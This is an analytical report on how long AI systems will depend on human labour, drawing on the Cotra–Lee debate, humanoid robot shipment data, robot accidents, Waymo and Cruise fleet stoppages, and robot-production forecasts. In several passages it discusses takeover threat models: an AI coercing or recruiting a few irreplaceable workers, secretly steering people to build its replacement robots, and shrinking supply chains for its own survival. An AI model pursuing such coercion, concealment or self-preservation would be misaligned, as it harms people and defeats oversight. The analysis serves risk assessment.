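Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee disagreed on Twitter, and the magazine Asterisk then brought them together for a debate. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, gave these estimates:

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | Unlikely |
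| Within 20 years | No separate figure | Less than 10% |
| Median | Within 10 years | 50 years |
| Never | No figure | 10% or 20% |

Lee bases his view largely on how slowly other robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, which were wheeled boxes that carried lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still far from common. He suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profit margins held it back. Waymo's self-driving taxis work too, but the company still needs years to build enough cars and obtain approvals. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots.

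Cotra thinks this clock has already started. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, and she thinks the robots are not very useful mainly because the AI controlling them is not good enough. If so, better software could make existing robots much more useful. Her forecast assumes large improvements in general intelligence alongside efforts to automate software and physical work. The improvements in intelligence are already visible. By August 2026, Binder was reporting that AI systems had begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open mathematical problems. Such results support her expectations about software more than they resolve Lee's doubts about motors and repairs.

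### Hands and touch

Lee doubts existing robot bodies mainly because of their hands. A robot can dance more easily than it can pick up a fragile object, because gripping requires exactly the right amount of force. According to Fortune (2026), the human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, which are densest near the fingertips. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, believes that today's humanoids will not learn dexterity however much investors spend on training them. He calls the idea that humanoids will take over human manual jobs within decades "pure fantasy thinking". Ken Goldberg, another roboticist, told Nautilus that robots can do backflips and run a half marathon faster than a person but are not close to human dexterity.

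Part of Brooks's argument is that without good touch sensors, developers cannot collect data on the signals that guide human hands. Critics point out that a robot does not have to sense things as a person does. Self-driving cars make up for the limits of their cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and a robot hand could similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared ones.

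Robots controlled by people also suggest that hardware is less of a limit than it seems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of a surgical robot that can peel a quail's egg without damaging the membrane. A person supplies the judgement, but the robot's hardware must be precise enough to do the task. However, a surgical robot is a specialised machine in a controlled room, so the example is weak evidence about whether a cheap humanoid could free a jammed connector at the back of a dark cabinet.

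Lee does not think robots need perfect hands. He says cheap, reliable robots could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

### Durability and repair

Lee also argues that even a robot with adequate hands can be useless if it breaks too often. He describes a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for 10, 20 or 30 years. People heal from small cuts, but a robot with a worn-out elbow motor may have to go back to the factory.

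Repairs matter even more without people, because robots would have to do them. If a robot works for *H* hours between breakdowns, and each repair takes *R* hours of robot labour, including making parts, repairs take up a share *R*/*H* of the fleet's work. With *H* = 100 and *R* = 20, a fifth of the work would go on repairs. If *R* reached *H*, the robots would spend all their working time repairing one another.

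Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate from production that doubled every year, once everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough. Lee accepts that costs fall predictably as manufacturing expands, but he considers reliability much harder to forecast. Waymo's software handled about 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and he says it was very hard to predict how long the company would take to reach 99.99%.

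### Unwritten knowledge in chip factories

Thousands of chip workers in Taiwan have learned things from experience that aren't in any manual, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Lee thinks that if all the chip industry's employees disappeared but their machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

Cotra replies that companies could train AI systems on these tasks because automating them would be profitable, in which case the models would already have much of the knowledge. She adds that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

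Lee doubts that the profits would be so large. He suspects that chip factories have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly to fix the machines, so replacing them would save wages without producing many more chips. Cotra answers that the incentive comes from building more factories, because AI companies want more chips than they can get from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. The interviewer, Clara Collier, adds that American plants struggle to find trained staff.

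Lee's thought experiment counts most against the idea of an AI that kills everyone suddenly and then tries to learn their jobs. It counts less against Cotra's forecast, in which AI systems first work beside people for years. Even then, companies would have to automate the unprofitable parts of the supply chain as well as the profitable ones. Collier points out that the work to be automated includes mining, logistics and many minor components. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover these tasks, much as language models learned many kinds of intellectual work at about the same time.

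### Specialised machines with a few people

Lee expects businesses to prefer specialised machines to humanoids for most jobs. A simple robot bolted to the floor may do 90% of a task more cheaply and reliably, and a person can repair it, carry parts to it or unload the self-driving lorry that delivers them. Over time, machines might do 95% to 99% of the work, with people still doing the rest.

This could leave AI dependent on people even after extensive automation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that human labour has always complemented machines, so a shortage of people eventually limits how much additional machines can produce. If people's share of the work fell from 10% to 1% while total work grew tenfold, industry would need as many people as before. An industrial base can escape this limit only if machines replace almost all skilled human labour. Binder calculates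 that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year.

Lee therefore treats the spread of humanoids as an early warning. He thinks that if humanoids took a growing share of all jobs, full automation could follow after a decade or so. Rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would suggest to him that people were keeping an essential role. Cotra would also treat progress by specialised machines as a warning. She wants to track the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoids that companies make, and the tasks that people still do in chip factories and power production. *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI* proposes a simpler warning sign, a fully automated data centre that can keep running without a global supply chain.

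Robots may not be the only way for AI systems to keep running without people. Cotra thinks superintelligent AI might direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough capable AI systems would probably find a way, but thinks a new kind of technology could take decades to develop.

### How many people would still be needed

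Cotra thinks the number of people AI systems still need is more useful for threat models than the date when that number reaches zero. She guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people. She calls for a detailed map of the whole process, so that researchers could estimate how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems, and track the number over time.

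Older estimates address the related question of how many people today's technological civilisation needs. In Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010), the science fiction writer Charles Stross puts the minimum between 100 million and about one billion. Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation …* estimates about 600 million by adding the US population and the people abroad who supply it. Both figures count everyone in a society, including children and others who do not work, so they do not contradict Cotra's much lower guess.

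Stross's reasoning also applies less well to AI. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* quotes his example of a speciality that needs only 500 people but has to train 20 new ones a year to replace those who leave, as well as training their future teachers. An AI that had learned the speciality could copy the knowledge without training a successor, but it would still need people or machines to do the physical work.

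An AI might therefore replace experts before it could replace workers. Cotra describes unskilled people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow an AI's instructions. Lee agrees that a society could in theory run this way a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would refuse to take part.

An AI could hardly threaten or bribe tens of millions of workers without anyone noticing. Cotra argues that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds, coercing a small number of people or recruiting willing defectors becomes a serious route to takeover. The workers' skills also matter, because an AI could replace an unskilled worker who refused to cooperate, but a few hundred irreplaceable engineers could stop it by going on strike.

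Cotra thinks it plausible that millions of robots could sustain a large AI population with only thousands of people helping. Lee thinks thousands would be too few because the remaining tasks are spread over too many places. Somebody has to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables, and be present at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there fails. He is unsure how many people this would take, but says it could be millions or even hundreds of millions.

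Globaia's atlas lists 394 physical sites, so 1,000 people spread evenly among them would leave fewer than three at each, before allowing for shifts. The atlas also omits most of the roads, cables and power lines between the sites. But Lee's examples come from an economy that serves people. An AI that cared only about its own survival could abandon much of that economy, stockpile spare parts and concentrate its workers at the sites it still needed. It is unknown how far the AI could shrink the supply chain, and the number of essential workers could vary enormously with the size of the chain that remained.

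### Holding power while still depending on people

RAND's requirement that an AI be able to keep running without human support applies only to human extinction. Cotra concedes that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while people still do essential physical work. The systems could also manipulate or force people into building the robots and factories that would later replace them, perhaps in secret, as in the scenario *AI 2027*.

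The number of workers an AI needs to keep running is a better guide to the risk of extinction than to the risk of losing control. Even if tens of millions of people could stop an AI by refusing to work, they might keep working because they are afraid, well paid or unaware of what they are supporting. Cotra warns against waiting for an obviously self-sufficient AI population before putting alignment and control measures in place.

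## Robots in use in 2026: numbers, work and accidents

Manufacturers shipped roughly 54,000 humanoid robots from the start of 2025 to the end of September 2026, based on adding two figures from the market research firm Counterpoint. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* covers the first year, and ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026) reports the firm's count of more than 38,000 for the first nine months of 2026. Earlier years would add little to the total, because International Data Corporation (IDC), another research firm, found that shipments grew by 508% in 2025 (CGTN, 2026), which implies only about 3,000 in 2024.

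These numbers are small compared with the workforce that AI systems rely on, which Cotra guesses is tens of millions of people. Most of the 54,000 robots do far less than a full job, but if each did one person's job, together they would replace about half of one per cent of even ten million workers.

Other kinds of robot are far more common. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that about 5 million industrial robots were in use in 2025, up from 4.66 million in 2024. That is more than 90 for every humanoid. Its *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of 117,500 transport and logistics robots and almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025. RAND's warning about hijacked machines concerned millions of robots, but only tens of thousands of them are humanoids.

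### Why the counts differ

Published totals for humanoid robots in 2025 range from the robotics federation's 7,000 to IDC's estimate of about 18,000 shipped. The research firm Omdia estimates that 13,000 were shipped, according to China Daily's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026), and Counterpoint puts the number installed at 16,000.

The three research firms give similar figures for the largest maker, AgiBot of Shanghai. Omdia credits it with just over 5,100 robots in 2025 and IDC with about 5,200, while Counterpoint's estimate of its market share implies about 5,000. The gap of 5,000 between the firms' lowest and highest totals must therefore come from other companies.

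The federation's figure is low mainly because it includes only humanoids taller than 140 centimetres that companies sell for commercial and professional uses other than research and entertainment. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, is about 130 centimetres tall, too short to be included. Only about 1,300 of the AgiBot robots in IDC's count for 2025 were full-size. The federation also bases its service-robot figures on a sample of 238 suppliers and does not scale them up to the whole industry.

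For the first half of 2026, the firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 humanoids, against about 5,100 a year earlier, according to TechNode. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 and IDC nearly 25,000. Breaking the totals down by maker shows where the firms disagree:

| Who counted | Total, first half of 2026 | AgiBot | Unitree | Everyone else (by subtraction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
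| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | about 4,800 |
| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | about 5,300 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | about 11,000 |

IDC counts fewer robots from the two leading makers than Counterpoint does but about twice as many from smaller makers, which gives it the highest total of the research firms. There are many smaller makers, as China alone had more than 140 humanoid manufacturers in 2025. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a higher figure from a Chinese industry alliance, which claims that Chinese companies shipped over 30,000 robots in the half-year. An industry alliance has an interest in reporting a large number, so the research firms' figures are safer to rely on.

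Some of these robots have wheels instead of legs. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) explains that the federation requires a human-like appearance and the ability to operate autonomously in places designed for people, but a robot on wheels can qualify. Counterpoint includes AgiBot's G series, whose G2 model has wheels. A wheeled robot cannot climb stairs to reach a switch, but it could work on the level floor of a data centre, and it is less likely to fall over when somebody cuts its power. A threat model should therefore treat the two designs separately, but the headline totals combine them.

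A shipped robot has left its maker, and an installed robot has reached the place where a customer plans to use it. Either may be idle because it is in storage, broken or waiting for software. The federation estimates how many industrial robots are still in operation, but the humanoid figures are all annual sales, shipments or installations. The total of 54,000 is therefore close to an upper limit on the number in use at the end of September.

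Counterpoint's figures for AgiBot from the start of 2025 to the end of September 2026 add up to about 19,300. This is close to the 20,000 humanoids the company said it had made by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The match suggests that AgiBot is not building up a large unsold stock, although Counterpoint may have relied partly on the company's own data.

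Estimates for the whole of 2026 vary even more than the counts. In August, Counterpoint expected shipments to exceed 50,000, which now requires only 12,000 in the fourth quarter. Bank of America's estimate of 90,000 would require about 52,000 that quarter, more than three times the number shipped in the third quarter.

### Who makes the robots

Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, by Smart Analytics Global's count (TechRepublic, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, 2026). AgiBot had 44% of the world market and Unitree 31%. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports IDC's slightly lower figure of 95% for Chinese makers.

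The two market leaders, AgiBot and Unitree, have since lost share. Counterpoint put their combined share at about three-quarters in the first half of the year but only 55% in the third quarter, when AgiBot had 28.8% and Unitree 26.1%. UBTech's share rose from 4.4% to 19.8%, which means it shipped roughly 3,200 robots in those three months, after about 1,000 in the previous six. A less concentrated market limits how many robots a single bad update can reach. An update from AgiBot could reach at most about 20,000 humanoids, and probably fewer, because the company sells several quite different models.

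American output is much smaller and harder to estimate. Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred robots or fewer in 2025, according to Omdia figures cited in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026). The six largest makers in Omdia's ranking were all Chinese (Shanghai Stock Exchange, 2026). But Counterpoint ranked Tesla fifth with nearly 5% of installations, which would be almost 800 robots, Robotics and Automation News reported. The estimates differ possibly because Tesla keeps many of its Optimus robots for its own use, and a count of installations may include machines that a count of shipments leaves out.

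Given China's share of shipments, all makers outside China together shipped fewer than 600 humanoids in the first half of 2026 if Smart Analytics Global is right, or up to about 1,200 on IDC's figures. That total covers every maker in America, Europe, Japan and South Korea, including Tesla, Figure, Agility and the home-robot company 1X. These four companies are prominent in discussions of AI risk partly because they publish so much about their models, but on these numbers their robots are a small part of the world's fleet.

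Most of the robots also stay in China. IDC found that Chinese customers took about 78% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Since Chinese companies made 95% of the robots shipped, at least about 4,000 of their robots must have gone to other countries in those six months. RAND's concern about Chinese-made robots as insiders applies to these exports, which are spread across the world. In the United States, recent restrictions generally stop new foreign-made models from getting the radio approval they need for import or sale, although models with existing approval can still be sold.

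### What the robots do

According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research and collecting training data. About 19% went to service work such as guiding visitors, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehouses and logistics. With a total of 22,000 robots, the shares for manufacturing and for warehouses and logistics come to about 4,000 robots worldwide.

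IDC likewise found that about 69% of shipments went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8% a year earlier. Smart Analytics Global reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments. This seems to conflict with IDC's figure, most likely because "commercial" covers much of what the other firms call entertainment. For instance, AgiBot's small X2 is popular with Chinese companies that rent out robots for performances. A rented dancing robot earns money but does none of the work that an AI system would need for its own upkeep.

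Factories may spend more per robot than other customers. Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* attributes 17% of sales revenue in 2025 to manufacturing, compared with 26% to entertainment and 22% to data production. Manufacturing's share of units was lower, at 13% in the first half of 2026, even after rising. Prices range from under $6,000 for some Chinese models to about $99,000 for the MATRIX-3, which is 1.7 metres tall and has finely controlled hands. Because robots differ so much, the number in use is a poor measure of how much physical work the world's humanoids could do.

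Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) describes some of AgiBot's larger deployments. More than 300 of its robots have performed and given educational tours at a theme park in Hengqin since late September 2026. In ASDA stores, 100 work as shopping guides, and the half-size X2 works more than 10 hours a day there. At a factory in Nanchang owned by the electronics company Longcheer, AgiBot's wheeled G2 tests tablets on the production line, including their sound and radio emissions.

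Robots serving the public in parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the third-quarter increase in humanoid robot shipments, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). For threat models, this means that humanoid robots are becoming common near crowds sooner than near industrial equipment.

However, Chan cites Morgan Stanley's finding that many of the Chinese orders in 2025 came from state-owned enterprises, for places such as power plants and data centres as well as for entertainment. Power plants and data centres are the sites that an AI system would most need to control or maintain. The robots ordered for them may not be able to do maintenance. A robot that walks around reading gauges could not replace a transformer, but it would already be inside the site.

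Carmakers were among the first industrial customers but remain cautious. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that their pilots involve "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants". She also said many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work, because the buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted data to improve AI models. Even the federation's narrow count of 7,000 therefore overstates the number of robots at work.

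### How much of the work is autonomous

An AI model, a fixed program or a person wearing a headset may control a robot on a factory floor, and sales figures do not distinguish between these cases. The federation says that most current applications of humanoids are specialised and often require teleoperation, although its own definition requires a humanoid to operate autonomously. Presumably a robot meets the definition if it can work autonomously, even if it seldom does.

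Data collection relies heavily on teleoperation, and stage performances usually follow movements that engineers prepared in advance. In both cases, software keeps the robot upright, but a person decides what it does.

The tablet tests in Nanchang are closer to autonomous work. Gasgoo reports that the G2 carries them out independently and keeps up with the factory's pace. But the tablets arrive in a known position, the tests repeat, and the robot does not have to decide what needs doing. Its performance on these tests therefore doesn't show that it could find and repair a fault in the production line.

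Homes are much less orderly, and robots there still rely on people. In October 2025, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried Neo, 1X's home robot, and a remote operator controlled it during the chores she watched. Chan describes a cleaning service in Beijing that sends a human cleaner along with its robot, which can fold clothes and change rubbish bags. One customer enjoyed watching the robot sort her shoes but found it too big for a small house.

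People still make so many of the robots' decisions that the current fleet provides little evidence about how AI systems behave when they control bodies on their own. That could change without anyone buying new robots, because controllers such as SONIC let a model take over from a teleoperator. A company that has teleoperated its robots for a year will also have collected the data it needs to train a model to replace its operators.

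### Accidents with humanoids

The best-known accidents involve Unitree's H1, a full-size humanoid. In February 2025, a video from a festival in China showed an H1 lurching towards spectators behind a barrier before staff pulled it back. Some news reports called this an attack, but the organisers described it as a robot failure. Another video, which spread in May, showed an H1 hanging from a small crane when it suddenly began to thrash its arms and legs, dragging its stand along and knocking over equipment while two men backed away. Neither incident led to reports of serious injury.

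No public investigation has established the cause of either incident, but the crane video fits a known weakness of balance controllers. Engineers train such a controller with the robot's feet on the ground, where moving a leg shifts the body's weight. When the robot hangs in the air, the same movement does not have the expected effect, so the controller makes larger and larger corrections, which can look like rage. The head of REK, an American company that stages robot fights, gave essentially this explanation for a similar episode with its own robot later that year.

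If that is what happened, AI was involved only in that machine learning may have produced the balance controller. There is no evidence that a model planned to hurt anyone or detected that people were nearby. The incidents show how strong and fast the hardware is, but not whether AI systems tend to act against people.

CNBC reported in November 2025 that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, was suing the company. He alleged that he was fired after warning executives that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

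The small number of known accidents is weak evidence that humanoids are safe. Most humanoids have operated in laboratories, on stages or behind barriers, often with a person ready to press a stop button. An accident rate cannot be calculated because nobody publishes the total hours they have worked near the public. Known cases come mainly from videos and lawsuits, which are more likely to record dramatic failures than ordinary ones such as a crushed finger.

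### Waymo's driverless cars

Driverless cars provide much better data. They are the largest public use so far of machines that AI runs without a person at the controls, and American companies must report their crashes to the government. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

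Waymo did this analysis itself, and the result depends on how well it matched the human drivers to the streets its cars use. Still, the difference is large and was measured over a long distance. It shows that AI can run heavy, fast machines among the public for years with fewer injuries than people cause. This is evidence against expecting large robot fleets to be dangerous in everyday use, though humanoids might be different, partly because useful humanoid work requires constant physical contact.

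Injury rates are averages, so they can hide the risk of many robots failing at once, which is the kind of failure that matters most for loss of control. Suppose a company has 3,000 cars, and each has a 1 in 3,000 chance of stalling on any given day. If the faults are independent, about one car stalls each day, and a tow truck can deal with it. If instead a single shared fault has the same daily chance of stopping the whole fleet, the average is still one car a day, but typically nothing happens for about eight years, and then all 3,000 cars stop at once. Several years without a stall would therefore not rule out a fault that could stop the whole fleet.

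### Faults that many cars share

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power failure put out traffic lights across much of the city and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo said afterwards that its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The blackout produced so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waiting for an answer blocked junctions.

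Too many cars sent the same request to a limited group of people. The cars' software had not crashed, and each request would have been a sensible precaution if only one car had made it. Humanoids that call a teleoperator in uncertain situations would have the same weakness. A company with one employee for every 50 robots can manage on a normal day, but not when something makes all of them call for help.

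A fault in Waymo's driving software led its cars to illegally pass school buses that were picking up or dropping off children. Officials in Austin, Texas, reported 19 cases in the autumn of 2025, some of which happened after Waymo had updated the software to correct the problem. In December the company recalled the software on more than 3,000 cars. Until the fault is corrected, every car with that software may make the same mistake in the same circumstances.

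In November 2026, several Waymo cars entered a section of freeway closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. Nothing in Fortune's account suggests that the cars were trying to evade the police. The episode is still relevant to loss of control because a machine that misreads an officer's attempt to stop it can, for a few minutes, be as hard to stop as one that is trying to escape.

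### Stopping a fleet

California responded on 11 November by barring Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. Its cars kept carrying passengers on city streets. An operator with good control of its fleet can therefore disable one ability on every machine and keep the machines in service. The company loses much less money this way than by stopping the whole fleet, so it is more likely to order a pause.

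Stopping the cars does not repair them, and by the end of November Waymo still had no fix for one of the two safety recalls it had issued, according to Carscoops. A company can send a software fix to its whole fleet without anyone taking a car to a garage, but only after engineers have found out what to change.

Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, shows how a single accident can end a service. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California regulators suspended the company's permits, partly because they believed it had withheld information about the dragging. Within days, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. It also recalled the software on all 950 of its cars, because any of them might have made the same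 manoeuvre.

The manoeuvre that injured the pedestrian further was meant to be a safe stop. In the San Francisco blackout, the cars caused trouble by standing still. A humanoid could cause similar problems by freezing while holding a patient or in front of a fire exit. A fleet-wide stop command has to work for thousands of machines in different situations, including some where stopping could cause harm.

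Waymo can also halt its cars unusually easily, because it controls the software, runs the service and employs the people who monitor it. A humanoid maker often sells its robots to shops, schools and rental companies, which may stop installing updates or disconnect the robots from the network. Many owners would then have to carry out an order to stop, and some would lose money by doing so.

In all of these cases, when the operator decided to restrict its cars, they followed its instructions. Waymo's and Cruise's pauses therefore show that a company can halt a large fleet that responds to its commands, whether by choice or because a regulator requires it. They provide no evidence about a fleet whose software does not carry out the command, or whose operator can no longer communicate with it.

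## Forecasts of robot numbers and models of robots building robots

There are far too few humanoid robots today to replace the people who keep AI systems running. How long this remains true depends largely on how quickly their number doubles. Market analysts estimate how many robots customers will buy. A few researchers have instead modelled what would happen if robots built more robots, so that a shortage of human workers no longer limited production. In their models, the number of robots grows much faster, but only once AI can do work that it cannot do yet.

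### Market forecasts

Smart Analytics Global expects humanoid shipments to approach 60,000 in 2026 and reach 500,000 in 2030, TechRepublic reports. Omdia forecasts more than a million advanced robots a year by the early 2030s, according to Chan. Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a study by a management consultancy, looks much further ahead and gives two scenarios:

| Year | Baseline (million robots a year) | Optimistic (million robots a year) |
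|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 3 |
| 2035 | 10 | 30 |
| 2040 | 30 | 60 |
| 2045 | 60 | 120 |
| 2050 | 100 | 200 |

The highest of these forecasts for 2030 is six times the lowest. Smart Analytics Global and Omdia track shipments, so they can start from recent data. Roland Berger's model combines estimates of robot costs, demand, and how quickly supply chains grew in other industries. It assumes that an advanced humanoid will cost $20,000 to $30,000 and about $2 an hour to run. At that price, almost any employer would want one that worked, so the forecast depends mainly on when the robots will work well enough.

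All these firms have an interest in the market looking large. Roland Berger advises manufacturers, and its study includes a chapter on how they should position themselves in the new industry. The study describes current deployments as "dozens rather than thousands", which is hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's figure of 16,000 installations in 2025 unless the study counts only robots doing useful industrial work.

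At least one short-term forecast, though, has proved too low. Morgan Stanley expected China's humanoid sales to reach around 28,000 in 2026. Based on Counterpoint's count, Chinese customers had already received about 30,000 humanoids by the end of September, if their share stayed at the level IDC found for the first half of the year.

The forecast from Smart Analytics Global implies a sharp slowdown. By the firm's count, shipments doubled about every six months in the year to mid-2026, but going from 60,000 to 500,000 in four years requires a doubling only about every 16 months. A slowdown is plausible because most buyers so far want robots for research, data collection or entertainment, and those markets are limited. The firm does not expect household humanoids to reach a mass market within five years. In 2025 the Chinese government warned of a possible bubble in the industry.

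Growth also slows in Roland Berger's baseline forecast. Annual sales double every 18 months between 2030 and 2035, but would take almost seven years to double at the growth rate forecast for the late 2040s. If each robot lasted ten years, about 600 million would be in use in 2050 under the baseline and about 1.25 billion under the optimistic scenario. Morgan Stanley's projection of more than a billion falls within that range.

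Later studies sometimes reuse such projections as data. In *When will androids outnumber humans?*, Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026) fitted a growth equation to a path from 10,000 humanoids in 2025 to Morgan Stanley's projected one billion in 2050. The equation fits closely, but they point out that this is not evidence that the path is right.

### Company targets and deliveries

Tesla's record is a good reason to discount companies' own targets. In January 2025, chief executive Elon Musk told investors that Tesla planned to build about 10,000 of its Optimus humanoids that year and would probably manage several thousand. Even Counterpoint's relatively high estimate for that year is under 800. Musk had also hoped to produce Optimus in large numbers for other companies in 2026, but he now expects the first outside deliveries around the end of 2027, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes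 Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*.

Production has nevertheless risen quickly. Tesla went from making a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 to several hundred a week in August, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Managers want to pass 1,000 a week by the end of the year and eventually reach 20,000, or about a million a year. Musk says reaching 20,000 will take at least a year. Getting there from 400 a week would take between five and six doublings, so doing it in a year would mean doubling output about every two months.

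Few of these robots do useful work. Tesla keeps most of them for testing and data collection, and those in its factories perform specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. It plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. According to Lambert, Musk says the company still has to improve the robot's AI, hands and durability, including making sure it does not wear out after a month.

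Other makers also have far more planned capacity than output. Agility's factory has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year but makes roughly 150 to 500, according to Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*. Matrix Robotics, a Shanghai start-up, said it could deliver 5,000 robots in 2026, but by June it had made only a few hundred and received about 1,000 orders. AgiBot, by contrast, says it has made 20,000, so makers can evidently build simple humanoids in the thousands when they have buyers. Tesla has had difficulty making a robot with hands good enough for general work, which is the kind that matters most for replacing people.

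### How fast factories could expand

Denain and Rivière, at the research organisation Epoch AI, ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual tasks and demand became almost unlimited. They assume that people still run the factories. For comparison, they look at cases where war forced production to increase rapidly. American output of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. In the most comparable cases, the shock multiplied the annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2.

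They then checked which parts would run out. The parts in shortest supply are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Their sample humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry gets any. Meeting even Smart Analytics Global's cautious forecast for 2030 would use up all of today's output. Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to increase production about fourfold by 2030 without a surge in demand, and perhaps 10- to 30-fold with one.

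New factories take six to nine months to build in China when funding is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take around 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, annual production of 1.5 to 3 million by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million would be plausible, and more than 15 million would require unusually good luck.

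The sample robot has fairly simple hands. Highly dexterous hands could require three or more times as many reducers per robot, so the robots best suited to repairing machinery may be the hardest to make in large numbers.

### Forethought's three stages

People build today's humanoids with some help from specialised machines. If robots could do all the work, each new batch would add to the workforce that builds the next. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Forethought describes as a rough research note, divides this process into three stages.

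In the first stage, AI coordinates whole factories and directs human workers, like the people with cameras and earpieces whom Cotra describes. Forethought estimates that this could make workers about twice as productive and organisations about three times as productive. People who move into manual work after losing office jobs could add another doubling. Multiplying these gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

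This first gain could come early because it would need no new robots. The estimate is generous, because the best-run firms probably owe some of their advantage to better workers, and multiplying the two factors counts that part twice. Millions of former office workers would also need tools and machines before they could produce much.

In the second stage, robots replace human physical labour altogether. A single robot probably could not copy itself, but a network of factories could make all the parts, machines and buildings needed for more factories. Like Binder, Forethought expects humanoids to matter mainly at first. In the third stage, nanotechnology, extremely small machines build things, and Forethought expects these machines to multiply faster still, just as bacteria multiply faster than large animals.

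According to Forethought, the world's robots took six years to double in number most recently. The number of industrial robots has grown more slowly lately, at a rate that would double it in roughly ten years. Forethought estimates that the doubling time could fall to about one year once AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies, and supports this estimate with two calculations.

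The first calculation divides the value of a factory's physical capital by the value it adds each year. In American manufacturing in 2022, the capital was worth about twice the annual value added, so the sector would need about two years to produce new capital worth as much as it already had. Forethought thinks better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.

The second calculation estimates how quickly a robot could pay for itself. Suppose it costs $100,000 and does the job of an American manual worker who earns $40,000 a year. If it works three times as many hours as the average worker and is twice as productive, its work is worth $240,000 a year and covers its price in five months. But doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building new factories in weeks, at enormous cost. After allowing for this and for savings on human engineers, Forethought again estimates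 a doubling time of about a year, though it puts less weight on this method. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that outside investors might fund faster growth than the robots' own earnings would allow.

Forethought's main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". Eight doublings would take eight years at one year each but 24 years at three years each.

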